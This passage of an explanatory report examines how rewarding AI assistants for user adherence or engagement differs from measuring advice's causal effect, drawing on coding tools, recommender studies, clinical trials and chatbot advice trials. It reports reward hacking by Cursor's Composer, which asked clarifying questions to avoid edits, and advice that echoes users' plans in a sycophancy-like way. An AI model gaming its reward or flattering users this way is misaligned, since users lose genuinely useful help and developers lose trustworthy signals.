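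The two hacks are weaker evidence for the claim about users. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed people, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. The company doesn't explain how it discovered that problem. It caught the other hack, asking clarifying questions, by monitoring how often Composer made edits, not through complaints. Each question may have seemed reasonable to the person who received it, and the pattern was visible only across many sessions.

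Users are most likely to catch a hack that spoils their work soon and visibly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so code that works today but is hard to change next month could still earn a good reward. So could a reply that users like for the wrong reasons. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. Cursor expects agents to work for longer without supervision, so feedback will arrive less often, but it hopes the feedback will be clearer because users will be judging a finished result.

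### Acceptance and productivity

Companies value acceptance partly because they expect it to reflect how much a tool helps. In *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, researchers from GitHub compared usage logs with survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users in early 2022. The survey asked how much people agreed with 12 statements about their work, including that Copilot made them more productive. Of all the measures in the logs, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with a person's average answer, at 0.24. It therefore accounted for roughly 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in those averages.

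The researchers also checked whether accepted code was still there, unchanged or mostly unchanged, after 30 seconds and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes. Every measure of persistence had a weaker correlation with perceived productivity than acceptance did. They had expected persistence to be the better guide, since a programmer who accepts bad code wastes time deleting it, and they wrote in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), an earlier version of the study, that the result surprised them. One explanation is that a programmer can find a suggestion useful as a template and then rewrite it. Even a rejected suggestion can help. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer which function she needs but fills in the wrong details.

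This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding edits that persist, as Cursor does, or characters that programmers keep, as GitHub does. It isn't a strong reason, because the study covered short completions and followed them for at most ten minutes. An agent's edit that survives for weeks may be a better sign.

The study also measured how productive people felt, which can differ from how much they got done. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with 25 programmers that found no significant correlation between survey answers and how long they took to finish a task. People who like Copilot might both accept more suggestions and give it better ratings. Even if acceptance and productivity are correlated under normal use, a model trained to raise acceptance could do so without raising productivity, by offering more closing brackets.

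Measures of finished work avoid some of these problems. Cursor cites a University of Chicago study which found that companies merged 39% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program) after Cursor's agent became the default. Merged pull requests are a closer measure of output than accepted suggestions, though they vary in size and value. The 39% figure also doesn't show whether the people who accepted more suggestions got more done.

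Most of the evidence about these coding tools comes from the companies that sell them. These companies have data that outsiders lack, and Cursor and GitHub have both described failures of their own rewards, but they also choose which results to publish. Their acceptance figures don't show whether a suggestion changed what a programmer wrote, since she may accept exactly the line she was about to type, and Tab would still get its full reward.

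## Did the advice change what the user did?

Advice is usually meant to change behaviour, but a log of what users did doesn't show whether they would have done it anyway. A code suggestion, by contrast, still saves the programmer some keystrokes when it matches what she was about to type.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. Let *Y*₁ be 1 if a person would act after receiving the advice and 0 if she wouldn't. Let *Y*₀ be 1 if she would do the same thing without the advice and 0 if she wouldn't. The effect of the advice on her is

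effect = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀,

which can be 1, 0 or −1. A log can only ever contain one of the two outcomes, *Y*₁ if the assistant gave the advice and *Y*₀ if it didn't. Xu and colleagues call the other one the counterfactual outcome. Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, applies the same definition to recommender systems and points out that nobody can observe the effect on one person directly. The woman who wakes at four can't both hear about coffee and not hear about it on the same evening.

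The definition works only if people can take the action without the advice. "Gave up coffee after noon" qualifies, but "followed the assistant's advice" doesn't, because people who received no advice can't follow it.

Each outcome can be yes or no, so there are four kinds of people. Their usual names come from marketing, and this table uses the definitions in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024). The last column describes 1,000 imaginary people whom an app advises to exercise.

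| Kind of person | Acts if advised | Acts if not advised | Effect | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | Yes | Yes | 0 | 500 |
| Persuadable | Yes | No | +1 | 100 |
| Lost cause | No | No | 0 | 400 |
| Do-not-disturb | No | Yes | −1 | 0 |

After the advice, 600 of 1,000 people exercise, so adherence is 60%. Without it, 500 would have exercised, so the effect is ten percentage points. If the app receives a reward of 1 for each person who exercises, it receives 600, of which 500 is for exercise that the advice didn't cause.

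The same totals could come from 480 sure things, 120 persuadables, 380 lost causes and 20 do-not-disturbs. Again, 600 people would exercise with the advice and 500 without it. The average effect is the share of persuadables minus the share of do-not-disturbs, so it can be positive even if the advice stopped some people from exercising.

Advice can make people less likely to do what it recommends, for example if they dislike being told what to do. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) reports on an insurance company that phoned some of its clients. A statistical model ranked clients by how much a call was likely to help. Calls raised the rate of the outcome the company wanted by 5.94 percentage points in the top fifth of clients and lowered it by 6.02 points in the bottom fifth.

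### What a reward for adherence encourages

Suppose the sleep assistant earns 1 whenever a user does what it suggested. For any piece of advice, the average reward is

share who act if advised = share who would act anyway + average effect.

Training can raise this total by finding advice that changes behaviour or advice to do what people already intend to do. The second is often easier, because behaviours range from rare to nearly universal, while a single suggestion seldom changes what many people do. The figures in this table are invented, except those for the coffee example, which come from the start of this report.

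| Advice | Would do it anyway | Do it if advised | Average reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bedroom dark | 80% | 82% | 0.82 | 2 points |
| Give up coffee after noon | 55% | 60% | 0.60 | 5 points |
| Book the doctor's appointment you keep putting off | 10% | 30% | 0.30 | 20 points |

Of the three suggestions, the least effective gets the highest reward and the most effective gets the lowest. An assistant trained on this reward would learn to recommend dark bedrooms and mention the doctor less and less.

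The problem gets worse when the assistant knows more about the user. If she writes that she is thinking of cutting down on coffee, the assistant can earn a high reward by advising her to do so. It would then look persuasive in the logs while mostly repeating people's plans back to them. This resembles sycophancy, although nobody has rewarded the assistant for being agreeable.

Marketers have the same problem when they choose whom to contact. *Iterative Causal Segmentation* (2024) warns that a customer who is very likely to buy isn't necessarily a good target for a promotion, and *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (2024) calls sure things, the customers who would buy without one, "in a sense wasteful to target". A shop that sends them discounts earns less from the same sales. A chatbot loses little by giving redundant advice, but the user misses whatever it could have told her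 instead.

A home blood pressure monitoring programme shows the same pattern with real patients. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) paired patients in the programme with similar patients outside it. After six months, 74.2% of those in the programme had their blood pressure under control, compared with 69.0% of those outside it, a difference of 5.2 points. Among patients who started with uncontrolled blood pressure, the figures were 62.6% and 50.4%, a difference of 12.2 points. A reward for controlled blood pressure would therefore favour enrolling patients who already had it under control, even though the programme seems to have helped patients who didn't more. The study matched patients instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference may come from who joined.

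Sato found that recommender systems can be ranked wrongly in the same way. Starting from real shopping and film datasets, he generated artificial data in which he knew both potential outcomes for every user and item. In the shopping data, users acted on 18.7% of the items recommended by BPR, a standard method, and on 13.6% of those recommended by a method designed to maximise the effect. But BPR's recommendations caused 3.0 actions per hundred items, compared with 5.1 for the other method. In the film data, users acted on 30.8% of the items recommended by one system and 28.5% of those recommended by another, although the first system's average effect was negative. The sizes of these differences depend on how Sato generated the data.

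### Amazon's recommendations

Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a hat recommended beside them. Counting every click as an effect of the recommendation would include hers, though she might have searched for a hat next. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) call a click a *convenience click* if the link only made it easier to reach a page the shopper would have found anyway.

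To estimate how common such clicks are, the researchers used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar and agreed to share their history. They looked for products whose traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level. For example, an author's television appearance might lead many people to visit the page for his new book. If people also start searching for his earlier books, interest in all his work has grown, and the researchers can't use the case to separate the two kinds of click. But if direct visits to the recommended books stay roughly constant, the extra clicks on them probably come from people who wouldn't have looked for them otherwise.

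Suppose a product page normally gets 100 visits a week and 12 clicks on its recommendations. A sudden rush brings 1,000 more visits and 30 more clicks, so the recommendations cause clicks on about 3% of visits. At that rate, they cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks in a normal week, or 25%. This example is invented, but its two percentages are close to what Sharma and colleagues found across more than 4,000 products. They concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway.

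About 30% of all visits to product pages in the researchers' data came through recommendations. If the recommendations caused a quarter of these, their true contribution was about 8% of all visits. This is similar to a randomised experiment they cite, in which recommendations on a Latin American shopping site raised page views per user by 5–9%.

The Amazon estimate has several weaknesses. The products with sudden rushes were unusually popular, and ebooks were over-represented. Requiring steady demand for the recommended products also tended to select less interesting ones, which makes the estimated effect too small. But the method covers only one page at a time. If Amazon removed every recommendation, shoppers would probably search more, so the effect of the whole system could be smaller than the estimate.

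The study also covered only one type of recommendation, which was the same for every viewer. Personalisation makes the problem harder, because a service that predicts people's tastes well will often show them things they would have chosen without help. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, says it is difficult to separate the value of a recommendation from the appeal of the recommended title because of this kind of targeting.

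A convenience click can still be useful, since it saves the shopper a search. A developer who wants to reward saved time should measure it separately, because the number of clicks doesn't show how much time shoppers saved.

### Why followers and non-followers aren't comparable

If every user received the advice, comparing those who followed it with those who didn't can't show how many changed their behaviour because of it. Suppose the advice was to give up afternoon coffee, and users who gave it up now sleep an hour longer than users who kept drinking it. Some might have given it up anyway. The extra sleep may also have another cause, because people who follow advice may differ in other ways from people who ignore it.

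One example is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began in the 1960s and randomly assigned 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which alters fats in the blood. According to Curt Furberg's commentary in the James Lind Library, *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, 18.2% of the clofibrate group and 19.4% of the placebo group died within five years, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

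But men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died much less often than men who took less. The same was true in the placebo group, so the difference doesn't show that the drug worked. The table gives the share of patients who died, and includes a later aspirin trial with the same pattern.

| Trial and treatment | Took most of their pills | Took fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary Drug Project, clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
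| Coronary Drug Project, placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |
| Aspirin trial, aspirin | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Aspirin trial, placebo | 5.1% | 22.0% |

Placebo pills are very unlikely to have prevented these deaths. Men who took their pills reliably may have looked after themselves better, and men who became seriously ill may have stopped taking theirs. The difference can extend beyond the disease being treated. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which people who took a placebo reliably also had better outcomes for road and workplace accidents.

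An obvious remedy is to compare people who were equally healthy at the start. The original analysis of the Coronary Drug Project adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the beginning, but this made little difference. Decades later, Eleanor Murray and Miguel Hernán also adjusted for how the men's health and habits changed during the trial. As they recount in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), their first reanalysis reduced the gap in survival between placebo takers and non-takers from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. Their later estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points, with wide margins of error.

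Comparing followers with non-followers can therefore work if researchers know enough about them. Murray and Hernán had 39 measurements from the start of the trial, most of them repeated every four months, including smoking, blood pressure and heart tracings. A chatbot's developers usually know much less about their users. Murray and Hernán could also check their method, because they had good reason to expect that a placebo would not affect deaths, whereas developers who adjust for differences between users rarely know what the right answer should be.

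### A trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial to study what people do after asking a chatbot for advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In July 2025, it recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK's adult population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered some questions about it, and was then randomly assigned to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

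In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem with the chatbot. Its instructions either did or did not emphasise safety, ask for specific actions, and include personal information about the participant, and the eight versions covered every combination. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. A filter checked the chatbot's messages for harmful advice and replaced any it flagged before participants saw them. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

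Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. The difference is 16 percentage points, which the researchers also describe as a 27% increase (75.6 is 1.27 times 59.5). They conclude that chatbots have "substantial behavioural influence".

The 75.6% figure measures adherence, though, and comparing it with the hobby group's 59.5% doesn't show how much of it the advice caused. The hobby chatbot also gave advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, so the 59.5% is the share of people who reported following advice about hobbies. To find the effect of the personal advice, we would need to know how many people with the same problems would have taken the same steps without it. The trial's results are compatible with 55%, which would make the effect about 21 points, and with 70%, which would make it about 6.

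The researchers would have to add a group that received no advice and ask everyone about particular actions, such as exercising more or asking for a pay rise. They couldn't compare the groups by asking whether people had followed the advice, because the added group would have had none to follow.

The answers were also self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that seems most acceptable. Participants might have felt more pressure to report progress on a health problem than on a hobby, which would explain part of the 16-point difference.

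Personalisation was the only one of the three choices that reliably changed how many people reported following the advice. The share was 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 8 points. This comparison is fairer than the one with the hobby group, because both groups received advice on the same kinds of problem. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personal information made the advice more practical and useful. It could also have helped the chatbot suggest things people were already planning to do, which would raise adherence without increasing the advice's effect on what they did.

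Participants were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which is some evidence against the idea that they mostly followed advice that matched their plans. But the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so other differences between the conversations or the participants could explain this result. Participants' stated intention to follow the advice, recorded just after the conversation, also strongly predicted whether they followed it.

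Among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. The researchers found no clear sign that people followed high-stakes advice less often than low-stakes advice.

### Did following the advice make people feel better?

The trial also combined answers from ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, relative to each group's starting score. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened for about 6–8% of people in each group, whether or not they had received personal advice.

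People who followed personal advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the difference alone doesn't show that the personal advice worked. At the follow-up, the gap on the well-being scale was 0.11 points for personal advice and 0.17 for hobby advice. In both groups, followers also gave answers about one point higher than non-followers, on a five-point scale, when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. As with the placebo in the heart trial, following the advice may have been a sign of something else, such as being ready to make changes. Luettgau and colleagues raise both this possibility and the possibility that following almost any advice is good for people.

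Participants who received personalised advice had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those who received non-personalised advice, but no higher than the hobby group. The researchers think personalisation probably offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem.

For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use. Without the unpersonalised group, the researchers might easily have attributed those changes to personalisation.

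### When some people receive no advice

Many studies of AI advice measure only what people think of it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for example, measured how people rated and ranked advice, and notes that it did not track what they did afterwards. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and a decision involving real money, and included a group that received no advice.

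About 420 people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide alone. Participants found the chatbot much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

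The chatbot may still have had a modest effect, because the data favoured no difference between the chatbot and no advice by only about 2.4 to 1. Unlike the group without advice, the advised groups stated a preference before their conversations, which may have made them more likely to stick to it. The study also covered only a single decision about a donation, and people may be easier to influence when they have come for help with a problem.

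The advice may have changed so little partly because the model usually endorsed what participants already planned to do. It did so in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and participants' initial choices strongly predicted their final ones. When asked directly how to divide the money, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but with participants it suggested an average of £36.70 when it named a figure, almost the same as the human advisers. A reward for following advice would have counted many of these conversations as successes, even though the participants did what they had planned to do before they asked.

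## How can the effect of advice be measured and trained on?

The most direct way to find out what people would do without advice is to pick some of them at random and not advise them. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, published before March 2024, of text-based chatbots meant to improve habits such as exercise, diet and smoking. Only 14 of the studies assigned people at random. Of the 120 comparisons that measured a change in behaviour, 98 were positive, but without random assignment a positive result may only mean that people who sign up for a health chatbot were about to change anyway.

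### Withholding advice at random

Suppose the sleep assistant suggests giving up afternoon coffee to a random half of its users and not to the rest. Because the split is random, the second group shows what the first would have done without the suggestion. The share who give up afternoon coffee in the first group, minus the share in the second, is the suggestion's average effect on everyone who received it, including those who ignored it.

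The comparison assumes that advice to one user doesn't reach another. Developers also have to count the same behaviour in both groups, whether or not anyone advised it. Sato shows why this matters when an A/B test compares two recommender systems. What people would have bought without recommendations is the same on average in both groups, so a difference in total purchases reflects a difference in the systems' effects. Comparing only purchases of recommended items doesn't isolate that difference, because each system recommends different items and people would have bought some of them anyway.

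This design makes delayed effects easy to measure, since developers can keep the groups apart and compare them after six months. But one group has to go without the advice for that time.

### How many people does it take?

Small effects need large groups. If a share *p*₁ of one group acts and a share *p*₂ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

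The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Change in the share who act | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 90 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The same arithmetic limits what an assistant can learn about one person. If it reminds her on 100 random evenings and stays silent on 100 others, it can reliably detect only a change of at least about 20 percentage points, assuming that a reminder on one day doesn't affect the next. Most advice has a much smaller effect, so an assistant has to learn what works for her mainly from other people.

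### Encouraging people to use the advice

Developers who don't want to withhold advice can leave it available to everyone and randomly encourage some people to use it. Suppose any user can open a sleep plan that recommends giving up afternoon coffee, and a random half see a banner pointing to it. Of the people who see the banner, 40% open the plan, compared with 10% of the others. A month later, 33% of the banner group have given up afternoon coffee, compared with 30% of the others.

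If the banner works only by getting people to open the plan, the extra three points must come from the extra 30% who opened it. The effect of the plan on them is

(33% − 30%) / (40% − 10%) = 10 percentage points.

Statisticians call the banner an *instrumental variable*. The formula divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. It doesn't compare people who opened the plan with people who didn't, so it avoids the mistake of crediting a placebo with the good health of people who take it reliably.

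The result applies only to people who opened the plan because of the banner, not to the 10% who would have opened it anyway or the 60% who ignored it. The formula also assumes that the banner discourages nobody from opening the plan. If the banner itself mentions coffee, some people may cut down without opening the plan, which would make the plan look more effective than it is.

Encouragement requires much more data than withholding. A ten-point effect on 30% of people appears as a three-point difference between the groups, and detecting three points takes about eleven times as many people as detecting ten. Developers can wait for slow outcomes with encouragement too, but the difference in use between the groups will shrink if people who weren't encouraged gradually find the plan.

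### Randomising every prompt

Apps that send prompts can run a *micro-randomised trial*, in which the app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a prompt. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk.

For 42 days, HeartSteps could send a suggestion at five times a day, which each user had chosen. Each time, it suggested walking with probability 0.3, suggested getting up and moving briefly with probability 0.3, and sent nothing with probability 0.4. The researchers had first planned to send an average of two suggestions a day, but raised this to three when they noticed that people missed about one a day because their phone was in a bag or a coat. A wristband counted steps in the 30 minutes after each of the five times, which was long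 enough for people to act on a suggestion but short enough to limit unrelated steps.

With 44 participants, the trial had up to 9,240 moments to compare. On average, a suggestion of either kind added 35 steps to the usual 253, or 14%, a borderline result that could be due to chance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to get up had no detectable effect. At the start of the trial, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the usual number, but this shrank over the six weeks. Daily text messages to 93 students likewise added 729 steps a day at first and fewer later. A developer who tested such prompts for only a week would greatly overestimate their effect.

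Earlier prompts don't bias these comparisons, because the app sent them at random too. But the result is only the effect of one more prompt, over the next half hour, on a person who already gets about three a day. Qian and colleagues note that someone who walks after a prompt may walk less at other times and so get no fitter.

One recommendation for measuring effects that build up slowly is to randomise people once, at the start. BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, did this for step goals, although it randomised activity suggestions five times a day. Each person was assigned at the start either to a step goal every day or to one with an occasional day off, and the study compared the two groups' average steps over all 120 days.

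### Learning when to send a prompt

The next version of HeartSteps learned from each user's responses during the trial. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, wanted it to take account of prompts that help now but make later ones less effective. A full reinforcement learning method would estimate how each prompt changes the user's future, which takes more data than one person can provide. They used a single number instead, called the *dosage*:

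new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision.

With five decisions a day, one prompt's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much another prompt would reduce future steps. It is more likely to send the prompt when the estimated probability that the immediate gain exceeds this loss is higher. The chance of sending never reaches 0 or 1, and the remaining randomness lets researchers estimate effects afterwards.

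Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, puts the cost of prompting into the reward. A toothbrush with sensors records each session, and the app decides twice a day whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a session in seconds as

quality = time spent brushing − time spent pressing too hard,

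up to a maximum of 180, so that the app doesn't encourage endless brushing. The reward is the quality minus a cost, which applies only if the app sent a prompt. One part of the cost applies when the person has been brushing well and has received prompts on more than about half of recent occasions. Another applies to anyone who has received them on more than about 80%. Trella and colleagues chose the size of these costs by simulation. Their earlier brushing data came from people who had received no prompts, so they had to assume how quickly people would tire of them.

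Someone who brushes well without help produces a high reward whether or not the app prompts her. The algorithm therefore estimates how much a prompt changes the reward in a given situation, and uses that estimate to set the probability of sending one. The app can learn the effect of its prompts from a reward for total brushing because it has the option of not prompting and the sensor records brushing either way.

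Oralytics ran with 79 people for 70 days each, which gave 140 decisions per person. That was too few to learn from one person at a time, so it pooled everyone's data. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then checked whether the algorithm had learned anything in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Their method, from *Did we personalize* (2023), reruns the trial many times in a simulation where prompts have no effect in a given situation. If the simulated algorithm often appears to learn just as much, the real result may be luck.

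The algorithm seemed to learn that prompts help in the evening for people who have been brushing badly, have had few prompts and haven't opened the app. It also learned that they don't help in the morning for people who brush well, have had more prompts and have opened the app. Its estimate of the benefit of morning prompts rose during the trial for people who had been brushing badly and had received more prompts, but the simulations without any benefit produced similar rises. A developer looking only at that rise would have concluded that the app had found a good time to prompt.

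These results concern what the algorithm learned, not whether the prompts improved people's dental health. Everyone in the trial could receive prompts, so it had no comparison group. A follow-up trial with 230 people, due to finish in September 2027, will include one. According to BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, everyone gets the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group gets the coaching.

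### Advice to clinicians

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, an assistant that advises clinicians. It uses GPT-4o to check their notes as they write, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can still reject the advice. In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool.

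Randomising clinicians instead of patients allows for one kind of delayed effect, where an alert about one patient may change how the clinician treats the next. This seems to have happened during the study, as the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool.

For the other clinicians, AI Consult ran in *shadow mode*, recording its alerts without showing them. This let Penda measure how often clinicians ended a visit with a red alert unresolved when they didn't know about it. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts did only slightly better. Counting resolved alerts without this comparison would have greatly overstated the tool's influence. The gap widened after Penda coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues, so the measured effect is partly due to coaching.

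Doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found that clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

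A later trial at Penda made patients' health the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. Reviewers again preferred the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that detecting a modest benefit would have required more than 100,000 patients, which is consistent with the last row of the table above.

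The two Penda studies could mean that AI Consult helps patients a little, or that it mostly improves what clinicians write down. A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the second reading. Health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. The first draft is the counterfactual, so nobody has to go without advice. This assumes that workers try as hard on the first draft as they would if no feedback were coming.

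The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors at the clinics, who had examined the same patients and didn't know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. A reward for changing behaviour would have been high, even though there was little sign that patients would have received better care.

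### Many suggestions and one slow outcome

An assistant may make 20 suggestions in a month before a user's sleep improves. Working out which of them helped is called *credit assignment*. Developers would be guessing if they gave all the credit to the last suggestion or an equal share to each. If the assistant instead includes or leaves out each suggestion independently at random, developers can compare the sleep of users who received a suggestion with that of users who didn't. The other 19 suggestions are equally common in both groups on average, so they don't bias the comparison.

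With 20,000 users, about 10,000 people get each suggestion and 10,000 don't, which is enough to detect a change of two percentage points from 50%. All 20 comparisons use the same people. But developers can't test every combination of suggestions, because there are more than a million. If giving up coffee helps only people who also fix their bedtime, the comparison will understate the benefit to them, because it averages over everyone. And if none of the suggestions works, a 5% false-alarm rate will still produce one apparent success on average.

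Slow outcomes are also a problem, because developers can't wait a year during training to find out whether someone's heart is healthier. They use a quicker measure instead, as HeartSteps did with the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. The *surrogate index* is a more elaborate method that combines several early measures to predict the later outcome, using records of people whose later outcome is already known. Developers then estimate how much the advice changes the prediction.

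This works only if the advice affects the later outcome entirely through the early measures, and if those measures predict the outcome equally well with and without the advice. In the heart trial described in the previous section, men who took most of their placebo pills died much less often than men who took fewer, so an index built on those records would wrongly predict that reminding men to take a placebo saves lives.

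### A reward for the effect

Once developers have randomised data, they can estimate how the effect varies between people, which is called *uplift modelling*. A simple method is to train one model to predict what people do with the advice and another to predict what they do without it, then subtract the second prediction from the first. The two models' errors can add up, so if one prediction is five points too high and the other five points too low, the estimated effect is wrong by ten.

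Developers could also build the effect into a chatbot's reward. The chatbot writes its advice as usual, and the system shows it with probability *p* and otherwise hides it, as in Penda's shadow mode. If the user later does what the advice recommended, the reward is

1/*p* if she saw the advice, and −1/(1 − *p*) if she didn't.

If she doesn't do it, the reward is 0. The average reward equals the effect of the advice. Sato uses the same weighting to compare recommender systems. When *p* is 0.5, the reward is 2, −2 or 0. For the three suggestions compared in the previous section, it averages 0.02 for keeping the bedroom dark, 0.05 for giving up coffee and 0.20 for booking the doctor's appointment. A reward for adherence ranks them in the opposite order.

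The disadvantage is that individual rewards are noisy. For the coffee advice, they typically differ from their average by about 1.5, thirty times the effect. Developers can reduce this difference to about 1, without changing the average reward, by first subtracting the usual rate of action from each outcome. The system would still need thousands of conversations to distinguish an effect of five percentage points from zero.

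The system also has to find out what people did when it hid the advice. A toothbrush can record this, but a chatbot usually can't tell whether someone drank coffee, and asking might prompt her to cut down. The system could instead score every reply on the same outcome, such as hours of sleep, as Oralytics does with brushing. The sleep she would have had anyway then adds the same amount to every reply's score, so the system can compare replies without hiding advice. But a night's sleep depends on so much else that the effect of one reply would be hard to detect. Both methods would also reward the system for influencing her, and the one that relies on hiding advice would do so even if the change was bad for her.

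### When is it acceptable to withhold advice?

Withholding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it works. Giving everyone untested advice is also an experiment, but without a comparison group that could reveal harm. Withholding is harder to justify when developers already have good reason to think the advice helps. They can then use an encouragement design, or give everyone the advice at randomly chosen times and compare those who have received it with those still waiting.

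Penda introduced AI Consult in stages, so clinicians who didn't have it yet worked as they would have anyway. Partly for this reason, the ethics committee decided that patients didn't need to give consent beyond Penda's usual form. Shadow mode makes that decision harder to defend, because the system sometimes recorded a serious concern about a patient without showing it to the clinician. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. The Nigerian study avoided the problem by having a doctor examine and treat every patient independently of the AI's advice.

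Some advice shouldn't depend on chance. If the woman who wakes at four mentions chest pain, the assistant should tell her to get medical help. HeartSteps used a similar rule to withhold advice, never sending a suggestion when its sensors indicated that the user might be driving. Such rules limit what a trial can show, because the data contain no comparison between giving and withholding advice in the situations the rules cover. If an assistant always gives urgent advice, its trial can't show how many people would have called a doctor without that advice.

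## What happened when chatbots were trained on reactions and engagement?

Companies have often trained chatbots on signals that are easy to record, such as whether the user replies, presses a heart or comes back the next day. A/B tests can show whether this training made people chat more, but to learn whether the extra chatting did them any good, the company has to measure that too.

### Longer conversations at Chai

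Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' behaviour and used it to choose replies without changing the chatbot's weights. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

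The researchers tried several criteria for labelling a reply as good, including whether the user continued the conversation and whether she accepted the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one. They assigned new users at random to a chatbot with one of three reward models or none, and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each reward model with none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
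|---|---|---|
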